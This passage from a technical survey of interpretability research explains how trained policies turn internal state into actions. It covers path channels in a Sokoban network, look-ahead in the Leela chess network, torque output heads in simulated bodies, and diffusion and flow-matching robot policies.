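The subtraction turns a lead of 0.1 into a clear decision. Without it, down and right would both be above 0.98 after one round, and the box would have two incompatible plans. When the researchers set the kernels between "box down" and "box right" to zero in the real network, both routes likewise stayed active. The real weights also differ between directions. In one level with two equally good routes, down won because its channel reinforces itself more strongly than the channel for right.

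### From the route to the next move

The network outputs a move for the agent, so it has to convert the boxes' routes into the agent's steps. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so an "agent down" channel copies the "box down" channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box.

This produces a whole route for the agent, but the output head needs only the first step. Four more channels, one for each direction, isolate that step. They receive a positive contribution at the agent's current square, and each direction again subtracts from the others, so only the channel for the next move is strongly active there. The network then copies the highest value in each of these channels to every square of the corresponding channel in a second set of four. The output head reads the move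 from this second set.

On 10,000 recorded moves, the researchers edited the channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. This worked 99.7% of the time for the last set of four and 98.9% for the set before it. These results confirm the readout but are weak evidence about planning, because those channels are right next to the output. Editing the box channels, which hold the route, worked in 86.3% of cases. Editing the agent channels worked in only 53.2%, which the researchers attribute to the many moves in which the agent is pushing a box and the box channels determine what happens.

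### How much of the network this explains

The three layers have 96 memory channels. The researchers counted 59 path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. They found another eight that read out the next move and eight that mark objects such as targets. They left the other 21 unlabeled because they could not see a pattern in them.

One experiment erased what the channels had carried over from earlier moves by replacing their stored values with values computed from a single observation. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6% when done to all 59 path channels, by 41.3% when done to a random 37 of them, and by 10.5% when done to the 37 unlabelled channels. The unlabelled channels are evidently less important than the path channels, but they still contribute.

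The labels are also approximate. A linear formula based on the positions of objects and the agent's future moves predicted the box channels with a correlation of 66.4%. The correlation was 48.0% for the combined channels, not much above the 40.2% for unlabeled channels. The researchers call these figures lower bounds because the formula can't capture rejected routes or gradual changes in activation.

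Two kinds of behaviour remain unexplained. The agent sometimes saves steps by leaving one box to push another and then returning, but the account doesn't cover how it switches. Moving the agent by one square can also change which route wins for no apparent reason. The main mechanisms don't seem specific to one training run, though, because the researchers found path channels, extension kernels and winner-takes-all weights in four other DRCs.

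### Chess: a move with two parameters

In Sokoban the only action parameter is one of four directions, while a chess move has two parameters, the square a piece leaves and the square it lands on. The chess program Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, normally combines a network with an explicit search through possible continuations. Interpretability researchers switch the search off and study the network alone, which still plays strongly with one forward pass per move. Most use a version that is a transformer with 15 layers, 109 million weights and a separate residual stream for each of the 64 squares.

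Its output head computes two vectors of 768 numbers for every square, one for the square as an origin (s) and one for it as a destination (t). The logit of a move from square i to square j is the product of the two:

logit(i → j) = sᵢ · tⱼ

This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 logits. The head sets the logits of illegal moves to minus infinity and applies softmax to the rest. For example, suppose each vector had only two numbers. A queen's square has the origin vector (2, 0) and a knight's has (0, 3), while the destination vectors are (2, 1) for h7 and (1, 2) for f6. Taking dot products, the queen scores 4 for h7 and 2 for f6, and the knight scores 3 for h7 and 6 for f6. The head compares complete pairs of origin and destination rather than picking a piece first and then a square for it, and the same destination can score higher for one piece than for another.

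### A future move that affects the present one

A move's logit depends only on its start and end squares, so Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) guessed in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela might represent future moves on their squares too. They tested this on 22,500 puzzles that had a single winning move and that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, which makes sense only because Black's pawn has to capture it and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4.

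For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, on which Leela's top move was different. They chose alterations that hardly affected the weaker network, to avoid picking up simple rules of thumb. Then they patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time.

They measured the damage in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the alteration lowered them by only 0.55.

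One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry this information to the square where the first move lands. The head has a weight for every pair of squares, and setting the weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

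Jenner and colleagues cautioned that they had picked positions where look-ahead was likely and had not tested whether Leela compares several continuations. In 83% of their filtered puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

### Longer lines, alternatives and overruled solutions

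*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves. The fifth move often mattered, while the seventh was barely detectable and seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The results depended heavily on which moves landed on the same square. The head in layer 12 was important when the opponent captured on the first move's square and the third move landed elsewhere, but no single head made much difference in puzzles where all three moves landed on different squares.

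Cruz also found signs that the network compares continuations. In a set of 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good, patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. If the network followed only one line, disrupting a later move in that line should not make the other first move more likely.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network, BT4, by breaking its layers into sparse features similar to those of an SAE. They listed the 100 features with the most influence on each of the two most probable moves. The lists overlapped by 7.05% on average, and by 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Mostly different features therefore support each candidate move. In later layers, more of the influential features were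 on the move's origin and destination squares, where the output head reads them.

Their main example is a position where White's queen can give checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and another move, a pawn capture, 35.8%. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, the probability of the checkmate dropped to 9.3%, as expected if the network checks whether the square is defended. But removing a feature for White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability to 90.6%, so this irrelevant feature had been outweighing the relevant ones.

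Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) report in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that failures of this kind are common. They applied the logit lens to the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, to see which move it would have made if the computation had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the right move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output.

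Look-ahead worked much as before in the puzzles whose solutions the network forgot. The square of the third move still mattered, the head in layer 12 still carried that square's information, and a probe still predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

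Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for caution in the late layers. They steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. This supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, so it does more than recover answers that some layer had already found. The steering also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had solved before.

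The last layer is cautious and discards some brilliant moves, but it makes the network much stronger overall. In a tournament between the layers, the full network had a rating of 2268, while the version that stopped one layer earlier had a rating of only 1670.

### Does this count as planning?

Reinforcement learning researchers have usually reserved the word "planning" for agents that consult an explicit model of their world, such as MuZero, which searches using a learned model. Neither the DRC nor Leela's network on its own uses such a model. Bush and colleagues don't require one. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), a study of agents that forage in a simulated world, also rejects the view that sophisticated planning requires an explicit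 model.

The DRC clearly forms routes and follows them. Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions to establish. Bush and colleagues support it with examples of routes that change after hitting a problem, and the negative values at walls explain how some of those changes happen. But these values indicate only whether a route is possible. In one experiment from the path-channel study, the network was given two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer was missing three squares instead of two. In ordinary play the DRC favours short routes because they connect sooner, and the path channels contain no estimate of the penalty for each step.

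*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* nevertheless presents the network as proof that *mesa-optimisers* exist, meaning trained systems that pursue their own goals through internal reasoning. That conclusion depends on a broad definition of "goal", since the network selects roughly the first route that connects. The paper's description of the mechanism is sound whether or not the conclusion holds.

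Each plan-extension kernel fits the rival view that such networks complete learned patterns, because given an arrow on one square, it adds another on the next. The result looks like planning because a few such rules, repeated over many ticks, can find routes through levels the network has never seen and abandon the routes that fail.

Larger boards test whether the network relies on memorised layouts, which should be of little use there. The DRC had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, including the outer walls. It solved zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger ones because the path activations faded over long distances. Multiplying its recurrent kernels by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. The original output head doesn't fit larger boards, so the researchers read the moves with a probe. The result suggests that the rules are general and only their strength was tuned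 to small boards. With a larger multiplier, however, the network could get stuck in a loop.

It is less clear whether the chess network plans, and Cruz doesn't claim to have settled the question. The network learned to imitate the results of an explicit search by an earlier version of Leela. It may have learned to look ahead as the search does, or to recognise what the search usually finds. The head in layer 12 responds to particular arrangements of squares, which looks like pattern matching, but it responds to the same arrangement whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five. Probes can read the opponent's replies, but patching the squares involved has no clear effect unless the player's own moves use the same squares, which is a problem for the planning view. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

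In the forgotten puzzles, the look-ahead raises the probability of the right move but doesn't determine which move the network plays. An agent in such a position could therefore meet the third condition in the definition used by Bush and colleagues and still act against its plan.

Cruz proposes testing the network on positions unlike those in its training data, or on chess with slightly different rules. Unfamiliar positions under the normal rules would be the fairer test, because the network's input describes only the board and cannot convey a rule change. If the effect of the third move disappeared in those positions while the network still chose good first moves, the look-ahead would seem to be tied to familiar patterns.

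## Joint torques in simulated bodies

The Sokoban and chess networks score a list of moves and choose one. A network that controls a simulated body has to produce a number for every joint, often 50 times a second. The number is usually a *torque*, the turning force at the joint, on a scale from −1 (full force one way) to 1 (full force the other way). The output head describes a range of torques because there is no list of options to score.

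### From a bell curve to a torque

For each joint, the usual head outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, which together define a bell curve, or Gaussian. During training, the program draws a random number ε from a standard bell curve and computes:

x = μ + σε

torque = tanh(x)

The tanh function squashes any number into the range −1 to 1. It is common but optional, and some programs instead cut off values beyond the limits.

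With a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3, a draw of ε = 1.2 gives x = 0.86 and a torque of 0.70. The randomness makes the agent try different torques in the same situation, and training makes the more successful ones more likely. After training, researchers usually skip the draw and use tanh(μ), which is 0.46 here. The draws for different joints are normally independent, so any coordination between joints must come from the means and spreads, which the network computes together.

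The drawn and deployed torques can differ greatly. With a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 3, about 63% of the drawn torques are stronger than 0.9 in either direction, while the deployed torque is 0.46. A histogram of torques from training could therefore make a moderate policy look extreme.

Squashing also makes the torque much less sensitive near its limits:

| x | Torque | Torque if x rises by 1 | Change |
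|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.905 | 0.443 |
| 1.5 | 0.905 | 0.987 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.004 |

A feature that adds 1 to x has about a hundred times more effect in the first row than in the last. A researcher who steered this feature only when the joint was already near full force might conclude that it did nothing.

Ablation has the same problem. Suppose three features each contribute 1 to an x of 3. Removing any one of them lowers the torque from 0.995 to 0.964, but removing all three lowers it to zero. Removing them one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered much.

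Researchers can avoid this by comparing values of x, much as Jenner and colleagues compared log odds instead of probabilities in chess. But changing x from 3 to 4 barely affects the body, so x alone can make a feature look more important than it is. It is best to report both x and the resulting torque.

Some policies output something other than a torque. *GaitSpan* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that walk and run, follows what it calls common practice and has the network output a target angle for each joint. A simple controller then computes the torque:

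torque = Kp × (target angle − current angle) − Kd × joint speed

The torque is Kp × (target angle − current angle) − Kd × velocity, where Kp and Kd are fixed. Suppose Kp is 40, Kd is 1, and the network outputs a target of 0.5 radians. If the joint is at 0.3 radians and moving at 1 radian per second, the torque is 40 × 0.2 − 1 = 7 units. If the joint is already at 0.5 and moving at the same speed, the torque is −1. The network's output therefore doesn't determine the torque by itself, and a probe for torque might find little even in a policy that works perfectly.

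The four-legged robot in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) has a head that outputs 29 numbers. Sixteen describe a movement in compressed form, which a separately trained decoder turns into 12 torques. Another 12 correct those torques, and the last selects one of two gaits. The gait is the action type and the torques are its parameters. Training adds a small penalty when the means of the corrections and the gait number are far from zero, so that the robot tries both gaits about equally often. The penalty also helps keep the gait number out of the flat part of its squashing function.

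### Full force one way or the other

A Gaussian (bell-curve) head lets an agent apply any torque within the limits, but trained agents often use mostly the two extremes, a pattern engineers call *bang-bang control*. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) tested how much performance agents lose when they can use only the extremes. They replaced the Gaussian head with one that gives only the probability of full force in each direction. A body with 12 joints then has 2¹² = 4,096 possible commands at each step.

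They compared the two heads using four learning algorithms on simulated tasks such as running on four legs, walking on two, spinning an object with a finger and balancing a pole on a cart. They reported the results as learning curves averaged over four training runs rather than as a table of scores. In most tasks, the bang-bang agents did about as well as the Gaussian ones.

One algorithm, however, did worse with the bang-bang head on the pole tasks, and another did badly on the finger task, where it had also done poorly with a Gaussian head. In a pole task that penalised large actions, the bang-bang agent swung the pole up and balanced it but kept incurring the penalty, because it could not push gently.

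The Gaussian agents also used extreme torques much of the time, especially in the finger, walking and four-legged running tasks. On the penalised pole task, they used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to keep it upright.

The two kinds of agent may perform similarly without having learned similar behaviour, because the bang-bang head might make up for its coarser control by exploring better during training. Seyde and colleagues therefore trained new agents to imitate a fully trained Gaussian agent. Imitators limited to the extreme torques did about as well as Gaussian imitators on every task tested except humanoid walking, so the exact torque hardly matters in most of these tasks.

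Optimal control theory offers an explanation. Suppose that at some moment a torque a is worth k × a to the agent, where k depends on the state of the body. If torque costs nothing, the agent should always use as much as it can in the direction that helps. A cost changes the best choice:

| k | No cost | Cost of \|a\| | Cost of a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| −0.2 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |

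Most of the tasks had no penalty for large torques, so extreme torques may have been optimal. The full derivation assumes continuous time, no randomness, and a torque that enters the equations of motion linearly. Seyde and colleagues argue that the simulators' time steps are short enough for continuous time to be a good approximation.

They also found that extreme torques help an agent explore. In versions of the pole and walking tasks with rare rewards and a penalty for effort, bang-bang agents found the reward, while Gaussian agents learned to save effort and never found it. Penalties are therefore a risky way to get smoother movement. In the four-legged running task, penalties made the torques smoother but could lower the score on the original task, and they improved resistance to disturbances only slightly.

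The bang-bang agents handled noisy or delayed sensors about as well as the Gaussian ones did, possibly because a heavy body smooths out sudden changes in force. But all these tests were in simulation, where abrupt switching doesn't wear out motors or gears. Legged-robot policies from 2026, such as those in *GaitSpan* and *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, still output continuous values.

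When a policy mostly switches between extremes, researchers can learn more about its decisions from the torque's direction and the timing of the switches than from its exact value. To find the features behind the policy's movements, they should therefore start with whatever brings x close to zero, where a small change can reverse the torque.

### Recordings from a virtual rat

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) used methods from animal neuroscience to study the internals of a network that controls a simulated rat. The rat has 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head and sensors for its posture. They trained one network on four tasks: jumping over gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a bowl, and touching an orb twice with 800 milliseconds between touches. The network had to infer the task from the camera images.

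Sensory information passes through a *core* layer and then one to three *policy layers*, which produce the actions. Both the core and the policy layers have memory. Activity changed over one to ten seconds in the core and within a fraction of a second in the policy layers.

To find out what each layer represents, Merel and colleagues sorted moments into 50 groups by movement and checked whether groups with similar movements also had similar activity in a given layer. Activity in the policy layers matched fast movements better than activity in the core did, and the core matched slow movements better than fast ones. In networks with three policy layers, the first layer represented slow movements more strongly and the last represented fast ones more strongly. The policy layers also represented running in much the same way across tasks, while activity in the core differed from task to task.

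No layer's activity closely matched the joint torques, not even that of the last layer before the output. Merel and colleagues conclude that the network mainly represents behaviours and postures. But the head computes the actions from the policy layers, so those layers must contain the information it needs in some form. The study's method compares overall patterns of activity, so it can miss a signal that accounts for only a small part of the variation.

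Interventions support the division between layers. In the two-touch task, some agents approached the orb with a spinning jump. When the researchers held 64 of the final policy layer's 128 units at their average values, the agent could no longer perform the jump properly. When they did the same to units in the core, the agent still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. They ran these tests on only two agents.

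They also recorded the average activity during a spin and wrote it into the network at other moments, a form of activation patching that lasts for a whole movement. This sometimes made the rat spin, depending on its posture, and worked more reliably in layers closer to the output. Overwriting activity in the core rarely caused a spin but sometimes made the rat dash about as if searching.

The division between the core and the policy layers partly results from the design. Merel and colleagues trained the core only to estimate future reward, and the training signal from the actions never reached it. As the researchers acknowledge, this setup should produce a core that tracks the task and policy layers that track movement. A network trained as a single unit might divide the work differently.

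Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, trained later versions of the virtual rodent to imitate real rats. An encoder compresses the real rat's movements over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds into 60 numbers. A decoder combines these with the current state of the simulated body and outputs 38 torques. The researchers then compared the network's activity with recordings from two movement-related areas of the rats' brains.

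The decoder's first layer predicted the activity of the rats' neurons best, ahead of the network's final actions, measured joint angles and estimated forces. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) later reported in an *Author Correction* that a software bug had excluded many usable neurons, and that fixing it raised the count from 2,092 to 3,831 without changing the conclusions. The match between the decoder and the neurons suggests that these brain areas help convert intended movements into forces. It is weaker evidence about how the network does so, because two systems can have similar activity without computing it in the same way.

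For each of the 60 numbers, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread, as the usual output head does for a torque, and the decoder receives a random draw. In another experiment, Aldarondo and colleagues repeated the draw 50 times at each step and found that different torques varied most depending on what the rat was doing. When they made all the spreads equal, or swapped the large and small ones, while keeping the overall amount of noise the same, the rat imitated less accurately and failed more often. The network had evidently learned to keep noise out of the parts of a movement where it would do the most harm. Versions with more noise performed slightly worse, so the noise itself was no advantage.

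Walking also needs a rhythm, and Merel and colleagues found one in the policy layers, where units became active one after another during each stride. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) describes something similar in a real four-legged robot, where activity in the network's memory follows a *limit cycle*, a loop it returns to after a small disturbance. According to the paper, the rhythm continues even when the sensors are unreliable, and readings from a motion sensor adjust it for balance. Overwriting the memory with activity from another point in the stride could test whether the loop sets the timing of the legs.

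Loops in the activations aren't specific to walking. *Oscillating latent dynamics in robot systems during walking and reaching* reports loops in a compressed representation learned for a walking robot, then uses them to make a robot arm reach, a movement that doesn't repeat. A rhythm that a probe can read from the activations may also come from the network's input. The *GaitSpan* policy receives a clock signal as input, so a probe could read the phase of the stride without showing that the network had computed it.

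### Substitute models

A different approach fits a simpler model to the network's inputs and outputs without examining its internals. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) runs a trained policy for 1,000 episodes and records its observations and actions. It then fits a decision tree or a regression formula that predicts the action. People can follow the resulting rules by hand.

The tests covered only games with a fixed list of actions, so the results show general problems with substitutes but not how well substitutes predict torques. In a game about landing a spacecraft, one decision tree chose the same action as the original policy in 78.0% of situations but earned only 45.6% of the policy's score. A regression formula matched the policy less often, in 73.0% of situations, but earned 198.4% of its score. A few different actions can determine whether a landing succeeds, and a substitute's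 mistakes can take it into situations that the original policy rarely encountered.

High agreement can also be meaningless. In the two Atari games, one of the trained policies took the same action at every step, so every substitute matched it perfectly. Qian and colleagues rightly disregard those results.

*Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) cites a study by Acero and Li (2024), who built substitutes for walking robots' policies by distilling them into combinations of small decision trees and into mathematical formulas. Torques are in one way easier to imitate than game moves, because a predicted torque that is slightly off is usually still nearly right. But when a policy mostly uses extreme torques, a substitute can match them without capturing how the policy computes them. For example, a substitute that always output 1 when x was between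 3 and 4 would be within 0.005 of the true torque but would reveal nothing about what made x vary.

Even a tree that matched a policy's torques exactly would not show how the policy produces them. One walking policy could take its rhythm from a clock in its input and another from a loop in its memory, and both could move the legs identically. A tree fitted to joint angles and torques might describe both equally well. Researchers would have to stop the clock or overwrite the memory to tell the two policies apart.

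## Robot policies that refine noise into motion

The simulated walkers and runners learned by trial and error, and their output heads usually produce one bell curve per joint. Robot arms often learn by copying people instead, and people do the same task in different ways. A bell curve has a single peak, so it can't represent a choice between two good movements. Many robot policies therefore use an output head that starts with random numbers and adjusts them over several rounds until they specify a movement. Researchers disagree about why this works so well, and about whether the policies produce new movements or replay the ones they trained on.

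### Learning from demonstrations

*Imitation learning* trains a policy on recordings of a person guiding the robot through a task. Each recording pairs every observation o (camera images and joint readings) with the command a that the person gave. The simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, trains a network to predict a from o, without using a reward.

Most of these policies predict several commands at once, called an action chunk. In *RoboMME* (2026), a benchmark for memory in robots, the standard Diffusion Policy produces 16 steps at a time, which is 112 numbers for an arm that needs seven per step. The robot carries out some or all of those steps before it takes in new observations, and it can't react to anything new until then.

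The traditional way to train the prediction is regression, which minimises the squared error between the predicted and demonstrated actions. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead, and half the demonstrators steer right (+0.8) and half left (−0.8). Predicting +0.8 is right half the time and wrong by 1.6 otherwise, so its average squared error is 1.28. Predicting 0 is always wrong by 0.8, so its average squared error is 0.64. Training therefore favours 0, which sends the robot into the obstacle.

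Minimising the absolute error instead gives the median. If 60% of demonstrators steer right, the median is +0.8 and the robot gets past, whereas the mean is +0.16. But with an even split, every value from −0.8 to +0.8, including 0, has the same absolute error.

### Denoising and flow matching

A *diffusion policy* learns to remove noise. During training, the program adds random noise to a demonstrated chunk, and the network learns to predict that noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each round. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, write a round as follows, leaving out the observation:

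x(k−1) = α × (x(k) − γ × ε(x(k), k) + fresh noise)

Here x(k) is the chunk with k rounds remaining, ε is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and α and γ follow a fixed schedule. The policy in *RoboMME* uses 100 rounds.

*Flow matching* learns a velocity instead. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, describe the usual recipe. The program draws random noise z and a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with the demonstrated action:

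I(t) = t × a + (1 − t) × z

The mixture is pure noise at t = 0 and the demonstrated action at t = 1. In between, it moves in a straight line with velocity a − z. The network b learns to predict this velocity from the mixture, the time and the observation, by minimising the average of

‖b(I(t), t, o) − (a − z)‖²

To act, the policy draws new noise and follows the predicted velocity in steps of length Δ:

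x(t + Δ) = x(t) + Δ × b(x(t), t, o)

If a chunk has only one number and every demonstrator steered right at 0.8, then starting from noise of −0.4 gives a velocity of 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Four steps of size 0.25 each add 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, which moves the value from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.8.

If the demonstrators split evenly between the two sides, a given mixture could have come from either. The network then learns the average velocity, weighted by how likely each side is. At the start both are equally likely, so the number drifts towards the middle. Later, when the mixture contains less noise, its position shows more clearly which side it came from, and the velocity turns that way. A perfectly trained network would produce these values:

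| Steps taken | Everyone steers right | Half right, half left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −0.79 |

Starting from +0.4 in the second case would give +0.79. The noise determines which side of the obstacle the robot passes on, and the robot misses the obstacle unless the noise is very close to zero.

The output of such a policy depends on the noise as well as the observation, so researchers have to use the same noise when they compare movements with and without an intervention. The same edit can also have very different effects. If they added 0.5 to the number after the second step, the first column would still end at 0.80, because the later steps would correct the error. The second column would end at +0.79, on the other side of the obstacle.

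### Thirty demonstrations with a cup

Diffusion policies typically have over 100 million weights but train on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. Engineers also keep training them after the error on held-out data starts to rise, which is normally a sign that a network is memorising its examples. He et al. argue that these policies work because they memorise. In their view, a diffusion policy matches the current image to the most similar training image and repeats the motion that followed it.

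To test this, they trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations. The cup stood in a different place each time. The places were evenly spaced, apart from an empty square in the middle, and each had only one demonstration, so the policy never saw two different motions for the same place. The policy received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. They then ran four kinds of test:

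- They put the cup between the training positions.
- They moved it slowly through the empty square from one training position to another.
- They moved it gradually out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left it at a training position but changed the scene, for example by adding a hammer, altering the light, or replacing the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or dog.

The policy almost exactly repeated one of its training motions every time. With the cup between four training positions, for example, it closely followed the motion for one of the four. With unfamiliar images, it tended to fall back on the same one or two motions. A policy that generalised over actions should have blended neighbouring motions in the first two tests, got gradually worse in the third and behaved erratically when shown a cat.

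The researchers measured this with a similarity score:

S = 1 − (distance from the new motion to the nearest training motion) / (distance from that training motion to the second nearest)

If the new motion is 1 mm from the nearest training motion, and that training motion is 10 mm from the second nearest, the score is 0.9. A perfect copy scores 1, and a motion halfway between the two training motions scores 0.5. In the cup experiments, most scores were close to 1.

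The cat and dog results are less dramatic than they sound, because the pictures replaced only the fixed camera's view and the wrist camera could still supply useful information. The score also doesn't measure whether the robot grasped the cup, so a motion copied from a position a few centimetres away could score 1 and still miss. He and colleagues don't claim that the repeated motions were effective.

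He and colleagues added two simulated tasks in a workshop version of the paper, each with 196 training demonstrations. The average score was 0.88 for moving a can and 0.82 for putting a square ring on a peg, with average deviations of 2.0 mm and 4.4 mm, respectively. These motions aren't exact copies, but they are still much closer to copies than to equal blends.

In a further experiment, training stopped at about step 650, where the error on held-out demonstrations was lowest. The policy was still bad at reproducing even the motions it had trained on. He and colleagues conclude that the policy has to overfit to work. But the result may only mean that held-out error is a poor guide to when training is finished. Pan and colleagues found that several kinds of policy had about the same held-out error but different success rates.

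### A policy that is a lookup table

If a diffusion policy works like a lookup table, a real lookup table should perform as well. He and colleagues built one called the Action Lookup Table (ALT). Its only trained part is an encoder that turns the two camera images and the gripper's position into a short vector. Training creates two altered versions of each recorded frame, for example by changing the image slightly, and adjusts the encoder so that their vectors move closer together and farther from those of other frames.

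The system then stores a vector for every frame of every demonstration. To act, the robot encodes its current observation, finds the stored vector that points in the most similar direction and carries out the motion that followed that frame. If the best match's similarity falls below a chosen threshold, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar, which a diffusion policy doesn't do.

The researchers compared ALT with a diffusion policy and with a simpler table that compares images pixel by pixel:

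| Policy | Success at training positions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | 2.65 s |
| ALT, images only | 100% | 0.009 s |
| Pixel-by-pixel table | 63.3% | 0.09 s |

ALT takes 0.34% of the diffusion policy's time and about 0.85% of its memory (45.5 MB against 5.3 GB). The diffusion policy chose the right training motion in five of seven altered scenes. ALT also chose it in five and flagged the other two as unfamiliar.

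The success rates cover only cup positions used in training. They show that a lookup table is enough for this task, but a diffusion policy could reach the same 100% in another way. ALT also needed careful tuning, since at a stricter threshold the version without the gripper's position flagged all seven altered scenes. ALT's table grows with every demonstration, while a diffusion policy stays the same size, so He and colleagues expect ALT to scale badly to large datasets.

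### Policies that blend their demonstrations

He and colleagues also trained small diffusion models to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with 9.5 million weights and 20 training points reproduced only those points. With 100,000 points, the same network filled in the whole outline. On an ellipse, it could interpolate between nearby training points even with a small dataset, but not across larger gaps. Whether a model copies its training examples or interpolates between them therefore depends partly on how densely they cover the space. The researchers think robot policies might start to generalise over actions with enough demonstrations, but say this seems beyond the current state of the art.

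Later work by He and colleagues suggests that more demonstrations of the task aren't the only way to help a policy cope with unfamiliar scenes. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a revised version of their paper, compares three policies trained on the same data. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) blended demonstrated motions but coped badly with unfamiliar scenes. GR00T blended motions and coped well. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a model trained on images and text, and had already been trained on a lot of other data. In slides for a 2026 conference, He and colleagues describe GR00T's behaviour in unfamiliar scenes as a mixture of interpolation and memorisation.

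The lookup-table account therefore applies best to a diffusion policy trained from scratch on a few demonstrations of one task, and it shouldn't be extended to every policy that turns noise into motion. The three policies differ in so many ways that we can't tell from comparing them how much of GR00T's blending comes from pre-training.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. He and colleagues note that a diffusion model that solved its training problem perfectly could only reproduce training examples. But real networks don't solve it perfectly. Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* that models which generate images from text or actions from observations consistently deviate from the ideal denoising process, so conclusions about that process may not apply to a trained robot policy.

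### Does modelling several actions explain the success?

The obstacle example is the usual argument for generative policies, which include diffusion and flow matching. Pan and colleagues tested whether this argument explains the policies' performance. They compared flow matching with regression on 28 common benchmarks, using the same network designs for both, whereas earlier comparisons had often given the generative policy a more modern network.

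With that difference removed, flow matching was more than 5% better than regression on only a few tasks, mostly ones that require precision. The choice of network and the length of the action chunks usually mattered more. But the main comparison used the best network for each method on each task. On Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires a precise insertion, the best success rates were 86% for flow matching and 68% for regression. With the least suitable networks, they were 68% and 40%.

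Another test changed the starting noise. If a policy has learned to pass an obstacle on either side, starting from zero noise or averaging many outputs should send it into the middle. Pan and colleagues tried both, on tasks where people had expected several distinct solutions (1 is a perfect score):

| Task | Random noise | Zero noise | Average of 64 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
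| Kitchen chores | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The scores barely changed. When the researchers sampled many outputs at a single ambiguous moment, such as when the robot could go around the block on either side, the outputs formed one cluster rather than two.

This doesn't refute the obstacle argument. In a toy example with two actions for exactly the same observation, the regression policy chose an action between the two, while the generative policy learned both. But real observations contain so many numbers, and demonstrations are so few, that the data rarely include different actions for nearly identical observations. A regression policy can then learn to go left for one image and right for a slightly different one. In the kitchen task, deterministic policies completed the chores in about as many different orders as policies that used random noise.

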